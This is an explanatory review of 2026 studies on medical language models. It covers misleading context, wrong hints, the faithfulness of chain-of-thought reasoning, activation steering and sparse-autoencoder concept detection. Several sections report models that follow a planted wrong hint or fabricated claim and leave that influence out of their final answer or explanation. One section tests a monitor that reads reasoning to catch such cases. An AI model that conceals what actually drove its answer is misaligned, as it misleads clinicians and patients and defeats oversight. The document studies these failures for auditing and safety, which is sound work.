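In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 multiple-choice questions, asking each one as written and then with one sentence added at the end. In one version, the added sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that favored a particular wrong option. In another, it merely asserted that the same option was correct. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B below), the larger open model gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, whose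 full reasoning OpenAI doesn't release.

| Model | Measure | No added sentence | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | Chose the targeted wrong option | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| | Answered correctly | 47.4% | 19.6% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Chose the targeted wrong option | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| | Answered correctly | 66.4% | 42.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Chose the targeted wrong option | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |
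| | Answered correctly | 78.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the fabricated evidence did. In a subset of questions that R1-14B first answered correctly, the model chose the targeted wrong option 69.4% of the time after fabricated evidence and 86.0% after an assertion, but only 5.2% of the time when rerun on the unchanged prompt, so chance explains little of the effect. However, those reruns produced a wrong answer of any kind 20.5% of the time, so an auditor shouldn't judge influence from one rerun.

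The models' answers also depended on the stated source. GPT-5.4 chose the targeted option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to a guideline or another authority than when there was no assertion, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient.

Another model, GPT-4.1, then judged whether the model mentioned the added sentence on 1,153 of the questions, and it agreed closely with a human annotator. The written reasoning of the two open models usually mentioned the sentence, but the final responses often didn't. Depending on the model, 73% to 93% of responses omitted the assertion, and 10% to 54% omitted the fabricated evidence. Of the responses that omitted the assertion, 61% to 88% still chose the wrong option it named, and a doctor reading them would see no sign of where the answer came from.

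Linzmayer and Elhadad looked at 40 cases in which R1-14B chose the targeted wrong option and its reasoning never mentioned the added misleading sentence. They cut each chain of thought at regular points, attached the part before the cut to the original question without that sentence, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times. Any remaining preference for the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning already written. The wrong answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the reasoning when the added sentence was fabricated evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it was an assertion. The later rise may partly reflect the model's usual tendency to settle on an answer near the end, which the researchers could not rule out because they had no comparison with ordinary reasoning.

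They also asked a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, to spot the misled answers without seeing the added sentence. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal answers by mistake, it caught 46% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers by reading the reasoning. Giving it a description of the warning signs raised this to 78%, compared with at most 32% for any model when it read the final responses instead. The researchers wrote that description using the same data, so the 78% and 32% are probably optimistic. If 1 answer in 100 were misled, about 86% of the answers flagged at this threshold would be false alarms, even if the monitor caught 78% of the misled ones.

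The study shows that a short piece of context can change a medical answer without being mentioned in the response. Its rates may not apply to retrieved passages, because a single sentence after a list of options is much simpler than a guideline or a long patient record. A model may also treat "The correct answer is D" as an instruction from the user.

### A wrong hint from colleagues

In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tried to make a model ignore a bad hint. They gave MedGemma-27B, Google's open medical model, 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, with and without a sentence claiming that most of the user's colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. In 135 cases (10.6%), the model switched from the right answer to the suggested one.

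The researchers recorded the activations in these cases with and without the hint and averaged the difference at each layer. They then steered the model (changed its behavior by altering its activations) by subtracting this average as it ran. Steering worked best at layer 29, where it restored the right answer in 21.9% of cases and preserved 91.2% of the correct answers the model gave without a hint. Sorting the cases into two groups, each with its own average, restored up to 29.2% but preserved only 73.0%. Suppressing the individual features that had changed most restored no right answers.

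These percentages match whole numbers out of 137 cases, close to the reported 135. If 137 is the correct total, the gentler method corrected 30 answers and spoiled 12, while the stronger one corrected 40 and spoiled 37. The researchers appear to have calculated the averages from the same cases they tried to correct, so the results on new questions could be worse. They tested one model and one kind of hint, had the model answer with a single letter, and didn't compare steering with telling the model to ignore the hint.

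### Following the document or overriding it

Retrieval depends on the model following its context, which both studies treat as the failure. When Linzmayer and Elhadad added a true sentence instead of a false one, every model chose the correct option more than 88% of the time. Without an added sentence, R1-14B chose it only 47.4% of the time.

A model that follows its documents closely is easier to trace because removing the label changes its answer. A hospital can also update the model's advice by updating the label. If the label is wrong or out of date, the model repeats the error, as Ahmed and colleagues found with outdated guidance, but an auditor can find the faulty document and correct it for later patients. Outdated guidelines are particularly risky because GPT-5.4 relied most on sources with their kind of authority.

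A model that overrides a bad document protects the patient in that case, but the doctor has no source passage that explains the answer. The same tendency could lead the model to reject a new drug label because it learned the old dose. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz acknowledge that steering a model toward its own knowledge assumes that this knowledge is right, and could override a physician's legitimate judgment. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly argue that a model should rely more on context only when the context is trustworthy, and they recommend measuring its preference for context separately from the correctness of its answers.

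For questions that a known authority settles, such as a drug dose, it seems better to have the model follow the document and to focus on checking documents before they enter the prompt. Wallat and colleagues argue that when the model answers from its weights, it should cite itself or leave out the citation.

Software could also ask each question twice, with and without the retrieved passages, and show the doctor any disagreement. Given the April 2025 apixaban label, a model might answer that andexanet alfa is available, while the same model without the label might answer from its training that US sales have ended. The disagreement would give the doctor a reason to check, though it wouldn't show which answer was right. The method would miss errors found in both the passages and the model's weights, and it would roughly double the cost of each answer.

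## Testing whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Doctors tend to treat a model's chain of thought as evidence of reasoning, because they judge each other that way. Medical educators grade trainees' notes with tools such as R-IDEA, which scores the case summary, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) write in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that these tools generally assume the notes are a meaningful account of how the trainee reasoned. That assumption is much less reliable for a language model. Jiang and colleagues looked for existing tests of six parts of clinical reasoning and found that faithfulness, or whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning, had the weakest coverage.

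Many developers assume that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, shows how it computed its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers that used chain of thought. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the chain as an account of the model's computation.

### Editing the question or the chain

Researchers use perturbation tests to check whether a model's written reasoning is its real reasoning. They change one thing in either the question or the written reasoning and see what else changes.

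Suppose the question about the 84-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation is edited to lower her creatinine from 1.9 to 1.2 mg/dL. She still qualifies for 2.5 mg of apixaban because of her age and weight, so the answer should stay the same, but the written reasoning should now count two criteria instead of three. If it still lists a high creatinine, the model has either misread the edited question or produced the list from a learned pattern.

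To test the written reasoning itself, a researcher can change "she meets three criteria" to "she meets one criterion", leave the question unchanged, and have the model continue from there. If the model now recommends 5 mg, the sentence affected the dose. If it still recommends 2.5 mg, the original sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have recounted the criteria from the question.

### Redacted clues and wrong hints

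*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model wrote up to five reasoning steps and quoted the exact words of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "redacted" and asked the question again. In a separate experiment, they added a hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B".

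| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps whose redaction changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The figures in the first row measure how much the answer depended on each quoted clue, because Afolabi and colleagues redacted the clues from the question, not from the chain. They take the low figures as a sign that the written steps often didn't drive the answers, but an answer may also stay the same because the rest of the question still supports it. In one question, a baby boy has repeated infections, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which point to Chediak–Higashi syndrome. With "recurrent bacterial infections" redacted, a good doctor would still make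 that diagnosis, because the other two clues remain and the next sentence still mentions his bacterial infections.

Removing one clue at a time has the same weakness as removing one of two duplicate passages. A model that correctly counted the 84-year-old woman's three criteria would still recommend 2.5 mg after losing any one of them, so the test would suggest that none of its three steps mattered. Removing two at once would reveal the rule. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one at a time gives only a lower bound.

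Redaction also corrected wrong answers more often than it spoiled right ones (31% versus 5% for GPT-5). These rates are not strong evidence that the steps were useless, because GPT-5 originally got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong. A model's wrong answers are also likely to be less stable than its right ones, so they might change on a rerun even with nothing redacted. The experiment included no reruns of the unchanged questions for comparison.

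The hint results are much stronger. All three models lost at least 65 points of accuracy, and GPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed the hint 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned it. When the hint was right, no model acknowledged it. The researchers detected acknowledgments by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. The models may also have taken the hint as an instruction, as with Linzmayer and Elhadad's bare assertions. Even so, when an explanation left out the hint, a reader could not have told from it why the answer changed.

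A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed the models three worked examples in which the answer was always B, then asked a question whose correct answer was not B. The models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work in which similar cues lowered the accuracy of older models by up to 36%.

In the last experiment, the three models answered 30 posts from a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. For accuracy, the physicians rated GPT-5 at 4.03, Claude at 3.65 and Gemini at 3.49. The lay raters trusted GPT-5 (3.98) and Claude (3.91) almost equally. They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the physicians rated those the least complete. None of the raters could see how a model had reached its answer, so the ratings measure quality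 and plausibility. The ratings suggest that lay readers can't rely on their trust in an answer to tell a better one from a worse one.

### The chain-decoupling rate

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest medical test so far. They applied 30 types of edit, 17 to the chain of thought and 13 to the question, and collected about 364,000 generations from 14 models on four medical benchmarks.

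When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. The model's new chain of thought was still about acute mountain sickness, and its answer was still acetazolamide.

To measure how often this happens, they made edits that changed a patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed a word such as "mild" or "acute". For each edit, they recorded whether the new reasoning chain mentioned the change and whether the final answer changed.

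| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention the edit | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The chain-decoupling rate is the figure in bold:

chain-decoupling rate = edits that the chain did not mention and that left the answer unchanged ÷ all edits

The table covers 10,615 edits on the 11 open models. The researchers saved only the answers from the three closed models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5), so they couldn't calculate the rate for them. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 25.6% to 95.9%. Two models with very high rates wrote chains of only about 21 words, which leaves little room to mention anything. Without those two, the overall rate was 68.5%.

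Software counted a chain as mentioning an edit if it contained the new word. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about half of these "mentions" were false. A language model that judged meaning instead of matching words agreed better with the human labels and gave almost the same overall rate, 74.3%.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

The measurement is sound, but it doesn't show that 72.9% of the chains were unfaithful, because the models were usually right to keep their answers. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither saw a clear change in the correct answer. About a quarter of the reviewed questions had only an irrelevant sentence added, so the 98.5% figure is somewhat less informative about the edits in the table. The stricter clinician also judged 26.9% of the edited questions medically invalid.

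A faithful chain can omit the patient's sex if sex has no bearing on the diagnosis. A chain that misreads the question may also be faithful. For example, Llama-3.1-8B may have processed "chronic mountain sickness" as the more familiar acute kind, in which case its chain accurately showed the misreading. A doctor could catch that error by comparing the chain with the question.

The 16.6% of edits that changed the answer without appearing in the chain are more worrying, because the reader got no sign that the edit had affected the answer. These edits make up about 85% of those that changed an answer. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers from a broader set of edits, and both judged 10 of them harmful.

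Xu and colleagues support their conclusion with two other tests. In one, they edited the chain, removed the final answer and had the model continue. The edits included deleting a step, swapping two steps and changing a number. Average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. They conclude that the chains don't drive the answers.

Average accuracy is the wrong measure for this, because answers that become wrong can cancel out answers that become right. The paper also reports how often individual answers changed, and those figures lead to a different conclusion. The table shows the seven open models with results for both edits.

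| Model | Answers that changed when the chain was cut short | Answers that changed when an irrelevant sentence was inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 3% |
| Med42-8B | 23% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 15% |
| Meditron-7B | 53% | 40% |

The question stayed the same and the models always picked their most likely next token, so nearly all of these changes must have come from the different chain text. This means the chain affected the answer at least some of the time. For Meditron, even an irrelevant sentence had a large effect, which looks more like instability than reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gap between 17% and 1% suggests that the missing steps mattered. The test probably understates the chain's role, since a model given a shortened chain can write the missing steps again.

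The other test compared answers with and without a chain. For the nine open models not specially trained to reason, writing a chain changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points, so most of them could answer about as well without one. Llama-3.1-8B, however, lost 12.1 points when it wrote a chain, so the chain very likely influenced its answers.

The open models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the closed ones are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the rate for a current frontier model could be much higher or lower.

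### When a model defers to an edited chain

If a model changes its answer after someone edits its written reasoning, it may have used the reasoning, or it may have deferred to a confident piece of text in its prompt, as models do with a wrong hint. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations in two medical models that answer questions about X-rays and other scans.

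Each model first answered a question and gave its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as "left" to "right", and worked out which answer the edited version implied. The researchers gave the edited reasoning back to the original model either in the prompt, labelled "Evidence" with an instruction to trust it, or in place of the model's own reasoning, so that it only had to write the answer.

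| Model | Edited text presented as | Answer followed the edit | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Evidence | 33.3% | 63.7% |
| | The model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 23.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | Evidence | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| | The model's own reasoning | 61.6% | 38.4% |

So LLaVA-Med's answers appear mostly independent of its written reasoning in one version of the test and mostly dependent on it in the other. Anyone who reports a decoupling rate for edited chains should therefore say how the model received the edit.

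Deference explained part of MedGemma's behavior. Its answers changed 55.9% of the time with the instruction to trust the evidence and 46.9% without it. It also followed the same text slightly more often when the label attributed it to a senior radiologist (46.1%) than to a medical student (42.5%). LLaVA-Med showed neither effect clearly. Its answers changed only 18.4% of the time when the label was "Your own earlier finding", compared with 38.0% under the neutral label. Telling a model that a text is its own evidently has a very different effect from placing the text in its reasoning.

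Even the higher figures show only that a false statement in the right place can override what the model would otherwise have said about the scan. They don't prove that the original reasoning produced the original answer, because a model might follow any text in that position, including text that merely justified a decision it had already reached.

The two models were also worst at following changes between left and right. When the edit was placed in the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of these changes and MedGemma 47.4%, though each figure is based on fewer than 40 questions. The chain would therefore be least reliable for a radiologist using it to check which side a finding is on.

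### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it. They set four conditions for a faithful chain:

- Each step matters to the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning.
- The chain includes every critical cause of the answer.
- The reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic.

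The last condition is debatable, and Barez and colleagues themselves call it less strict, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

They argue that models often leave out the cause of an answer. In one test they cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also argue that the mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its computation comes from how models work. A model performs many computations in parallel and may reach the same answer by several routes, while a written chain of reasoning can describe only one. If someone deletes a step from the chain, another route may still produce the answer.

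Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful, since every explanation in words has to leave something out. In their view, tests that look for a mention of the hint mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one.

Three small models showed the usual result, omitting the hint in at least 80% of the reasoning chains where it had changed the answer. Replacing each of those chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the test settings, so some of the chains affected the answer even though they never mentioned the hint.

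The researchers also had the models write many chains for the same question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, writing more chains hardly raised this chance. These results support their argument only for some hints, and a doctor normally reads just one chain.

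Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has through the chain from the effect it has directly. The researchers mixed and matched questions and chains. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over the questions:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain) − p(question without hint, original chain)

indirect effect = p(question without hint, chain written after the hint) − p(question without hint, original chain)

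In a constructed example, a professor's remark favors 5 mg of apixaban for the 84-year-old woman. With the original question and chain, the model gives 5 mg a probability of 10%. Adding the remark but keeping the chain raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. After reading the remark, the model writes a second chain that never mentions the professor. Using that chain with the original question gives 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points, so most of the remark's influence comes through the second chain.

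Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor's hint in all three small models and in several, but not all, tests of two larger ones. The questions were not medical. The model they used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of them in a hand-checked sample, but they reached the same conclusion when they repeated the three-dots test on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

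The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain can skip some of the computation, and they want to keep using chains for communication and for monitoring models. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. The two groups disagree about chains that shaped the answer but omit the decisive reason for it.

The right standard for a chain depends on what the doctor uses it for. Suppose the chain in the apixaban example includes the argument that the woman's creatinine and weight are borderline and shouldn't count. That argument may well have produced the 5 mg dose, and the doctor can check it against the label and reject it, so the chain is useful to her even though it is incomplete. But if she reads it to make sure that nothing improper influenced the answer, it fails, because it leaves out the professor. Hospitals should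 treat a chain as a list of claims to check and never assume that the list is complete.

How much a chain matters may also depend on how hard the task is. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that models need their written steps for problems too hard to solve in one pass. Strong models can answer many exam questions without a chain, so chains may matter least on exams. They could matter more for a long patient record with conflicting results, but the tests by Afolabi, Xu and their colleagues don't cover that case.

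### Do similar cases get similar reasoning?

Experienced doctors are thought to reuse mental templates, searching for clues in a similar way when different patients have chest pain. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) looked for such templates in language models, using 750 chains of thought from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5.4 turned each chain into a graph that linked findings to the diagnoses they supported or counted against. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs by hand and found that 98.4% of their links were correct.

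Software then scored how similar the graphs were, from 0 to 1. Graphs of clinically similar cases scored 0.475 on average, compared with 0.472 for dissimilar cases. None of the 15 comparisons, one for each combination of model and prompt style, showed a reliable difference. Graphs were also about as similar when two models were both right about a case (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484).

The score is too coarse to show that models reason from scratch each time, because about 89% of its value came from the general shape of the graphs and only about 0.3% from shared findings and diagnoses. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466, nearly the same as real pairs. When Patel compared only the clinical content, similar cases overlapped more, but the overlap was close to zero for both groups. Two unusual lung cases may have few findings in common, and without doctors' reasoning on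 the same cases we can't tell how much overlap to expect.

The study measures consistency, which is separate from faithfulness. A model could reason differently about each patient and report its reasoning accurately every time, or it could write out the same template for every patient without using it to reach its answers. Still, Patel sensibly concludes that auditing one representative case may reveal little about the next one.

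### When the provider hides the chain

Testing a model's written reasoning requires access to it, but some companies show users only the final answer or a summary. The missing text may contain the most useful admissions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave hints to 12 open reasoning models on 498 general and scientific questions. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad found a similar gap in medical questions with misleading context.

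Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap could be that final answers are usually shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Keywords can also match a passage that mentions a hint but not its influence. Whatever the cause, patients and doctors see the final answer, which is the text least likely to reveal the hint's influence.

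This also affects how to read the results for GPT-5 and Gemini, which never acknowledged a wrong hint. Afolabi and colleagues asked them for two to four sentences of reasoning along with the answer. Both models can reason at length before they write anything for the user, and that hidden text may have mentioned the hint.

A hospital that rents such a model can still change a patient's details or add a wrong hint and see whether the answer changes. But it can't check whether the full reasoning mentioned the change, or edit that reasoning to see whether the answer changes with it. Only the provider, or an auditor with the provider's permission, can run those last two tests.

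## Finding medical concepts inside a model

Anyone with a model's weights can search its activations, as well as its written reasoning, for medical concepts such as the kidney failure of the 84-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation.

### Probes and differences between averages

A real activation holds thousands of numbers. This constructed example has two per note.

| Note | Kidney failure | Old age | Activation |
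|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | (2, 2) |
| B | Yes | Yes | (2, 1) |
| C | No | No | (0, 0) |
| D | No | Yes | (0, 1) |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labeled activations. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(kidney failure) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

With weights of (4, 0) and a constant of −4, the probe gives notes A and B a probability of 98% and notes C and D a probability of 2%.

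A difference-of-means direction needs no training. The researcher subtracts one average from another:

v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Here the difference is v = (2, 1.5) − (0, 0.5) = (2, 1). The score for a new note is h · v ÷ |v|, which measures how far its activation h extends in the direction of v. This direction points partly toward old age because the patients with kidney failure in this sample are older. A very old patient with healthy kidneys and an activation of (0, 2) scores 0.89, while note C scores 0. A probe can also learn to rely on age if its training data contain no old patients with healthy kidneys.

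### Sparse autoencoders

Both of these methods require someone to name the concept and label examples of it first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its own features, and people name them afterward. It has an encoder, which turns the activation into feature strengths f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative or weak values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. There are many more features than numbers in the activation, because models seem to pack in more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. In one common design, training minimizes:

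loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × number of active features

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features. Other designs penalize the sum of the feature strengths or keep only the k strongest features.

Suppose an SAE has learned three directions for the two-number activations: (1, 0) for kidney failure, (0, 1) for old age and (−0.6, −0.8) for atrial fibrillation. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction and sets negative results to zero. For note A this gives strengths of 2, 2 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 2) exactly.

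The penalty can remove a weak signal. With λ = 0.3 and an activation of (2, 0.5), using both kidney failure and old age gives a loss of 0.6, while using kidney failure alone gives 0.55, so training favors dropping the patient's age.

The woman in the running example has all three conditions. If each has a strength of 2, they add up to the activation (0.8, 0.4). The encoder gives a weak value for kidney failure, a weaker one for old age and zero for atrial fibrillation, yet the decoder rebuilds the activation perfectly from these values. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the SAE found the right concepts.

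### Reading a concept and using it

If a probe can detect kidney failure from an activation, the activation contains that information, but the model may not use it to choose a dose. For example, a patient's age and admission date may both be detectable when only her age affects the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes.

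An edit can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edited direction in which one part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while another part could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, so the answer changed by a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Conversely, erasing a concept that the model does use may leave the answer unchanged if the model has a backup route.

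### Concept centers in eleven models

After a patient leaves the hospital, a professional coder reads the record and assigns ICD diagnosis codes, which researchers can use as labels. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records with patients' identities removed. The researchers labeled each summary with one of 17 ICD chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, based on its main code. For eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, they used half of the summaries to find the concepts and the other half to test them.

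They averaged each note's activations over all its tokens, encoded the result with an SAE and computed a direction for each chapter, which they call a concept center:

v = W_dec × (average f inside the chapter − average f outside it)

To check whether the concepts were readable, they looked for the single SAE feature that best identified each chapter. They scored each feature by AUC, the chance that a note from the chapter scores higher than a note from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the best layer, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. An ordinary probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of the eleven models, so the SAE did not make the concepts easier to detect. The SAE's advantage is that a researcher can watch one feature switch on and off as the model reads and writes.

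The features worked almost as well in the earliest layers as in later ones. That may be because the notes included the written discharge diagnosis, which a model can detect without any clinical reasoning. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined what the features responded to by counting how many of the ten best for each chapter fired on different texts.

| Text given to the Qwen models | Features that fired, out of 10 |
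|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10 |
| Name of a diagnosis alone | 2.0–2.7 |
| Title of the chapter alone | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full notes from a neighboring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sports or food | 0–0.016 |

A diagnosis name is short and gives features fewer chances to fire, so the neighboring notes are the better comparison. The results on those notes suggest that the features are specific to their chapters. But the contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers treat the 10 as guaranteed because they chose the features using such notes, but a feature can identify a chapter well without firing on every note in it. A feature that fired on all of its own chapter's notes and 5% of its neighbor's would separate the two with an AUC of about 0.97, higher than any of the reported single-feature results. The researchers also didn't test full notes with the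 written diagnosis removed, which would show how much the features depend on it.

The paper's description of its data contains errors. Its counts for the 17 chapters add up to 9,217 notes instead of 8,617. The printed prompt also pairs many chapters with the wrong codes, such as circulatory disease with 460–519, which are respiratory codes in ICD-9. The labels themselves may be right and only the printed codes wrong, because the paper lists just 89 notes under the real circulatory codes, far too few for hospital patients.

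### Pushing on a concept

For the causal test, each model read a note and chose its chapter from 17 lettered options. The researchers added the true chapter's direction to the activation at the last token before the answer. They tried every layer and several strengths on one half of the notes, then measured the best combination on the other half. Four controls tested other explanations for any improvement:

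- **Shuffled labels:** They repeated the search for directions after assigning the chapter labels to notes at random. The paper gives no figures for this control.
- **Wrong chapter:** They added the direction for a different chapter.
- **Random direction:** They added a random direction of the same size.
- **Output shortcut:** They added the direction that most directly makes the model write the correct letter. This did not reproduce the effect, and in the model they report it was almost perpendicular to the chapter directions.

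| Models | Probability of the correct letter before steering | Change with steering | Change beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Qwen models | 0.376 to 0.581 | +0.041 to +0.069 | +0.033 to +0.094 |
| II-Medical-8B, a medical Qwen model | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Six Gemma models | 0.099 to 0.553 | +0.001 to +0.019 | −0.003 to +0.041 |

The evidence is good for Qwen and weak for Gemma. For two of the Gemma models, the margin of error includes zero. The last column can also make the effect look larger than it is. In one Gemma model, steering raised the probability by only 0.0015, but random directions lowered it by 0.032, so the difference is 0.033.

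The test also shows that a concept can be easy to read from a model's activations but have little effect on its answer. In Qwen3-8B, steering at one depth moved the probability of the correct letter by up to 0.283. At another depth, where the concept was just as easy to read, steering moved it by only 0.022. In a more extreme case, II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98% of notes, although its activations separated the chapters clearly. Adding the correct direction raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.062 to 0.135.

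Pushing in the opposite direction lowered the probability of the correct letter, which suggests that the later layers respond to the concept. But a model can respond to an artificial push without relying on that direction in normal use. By the standards that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose, a targeted change with the predicted effect is moderate evidence of a mechanism. Stronger evidence would include tests of other routes to the same answer.

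### Better diagnoses and clinicians' preferences

The researchers then had three models each write a free-text diagnosis for 1,624 notes, steering them at every token. Steering increased the share of cases in which the models named the correct chapter by 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the figures imply that about 46 answers became correct and 28 became wrong. Steering toward a wrong chapter made the results worse, and steering in random directions did not help.

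These gains depend on knowing the right chapter in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the department using hospital software is often known. But if an orthopedic patient has a heart attack, steering by department would push the model toward the wrong specialty. Adding a sentence to the prompt is much easier to try than steering and may work better. On the lettered task, telling a model that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points in ten models, while naming the wrong specialty changed little. The two tasks differ, so these gains aren't directly comparable.

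Finally, the researchers tested whether concept centers predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered each of 41 orthopedic questions with no assigned role, as a matching specialist and as an unrelated specialist. For each pair of answers, the researchers predicted that clinicians would prefer the one with the stronger musculoskeletal concept. An orthopedic resident and a medical student compared the answers without knowing the roles.

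After the researchers removed three cases and set aside ties, the predictions matched 55.7% of 194 judgments, which could be chance. Agreement rose to 66.0% for the half of the judgments with the largest differences in concept strength and to 76.0% for the top quarter (38 of 50). Both raters judged the same pairs, so those 50 judgments are not independent. The concept's strength may also partly measure whether an answer stayed on topic, since the raters complained that the unrelated specialist brought blood disorders and cancer into orthopedic cases. When the raters compared answers written in the matching specialist's role with answers written without a role, the predictions matched only 48.4% of their choices.

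### What a chapter leaves out

An ICD chapter is too broad for the apixaban decision. Atrial fibrillation and a clot in the leg both belong to the circulatory chapter, so the chapter's concept center doesn't distinguish these two uses of apixaban, which have different dosing rules. The study also labeled each note only by its main diagnosis. If the woman came to the hospital for atrial fibrillation, her kidney disease would be a secondary code and would not affect her label. The label doesn't include her age, weight or creatinine either.

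Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose broad categories partly because individual codes can be unreliable and partly because SAEs tend to merge narrow concepts into broader ones. Finding finer medical concepts may require an SAE trained for that purpose.

### Training on medical text

General SAEs learn from all kinds of text, so they may use much of their limited capacity on concepts unrelated to medicine. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) instead trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. They compared these SAEs with GemmaScope, a public set of general SAEs.

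The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variation in the activations. The comparison favors them because they were trained on medical text. Most of that text came from exam questions, so they might do worse on hastily written hospital notes.

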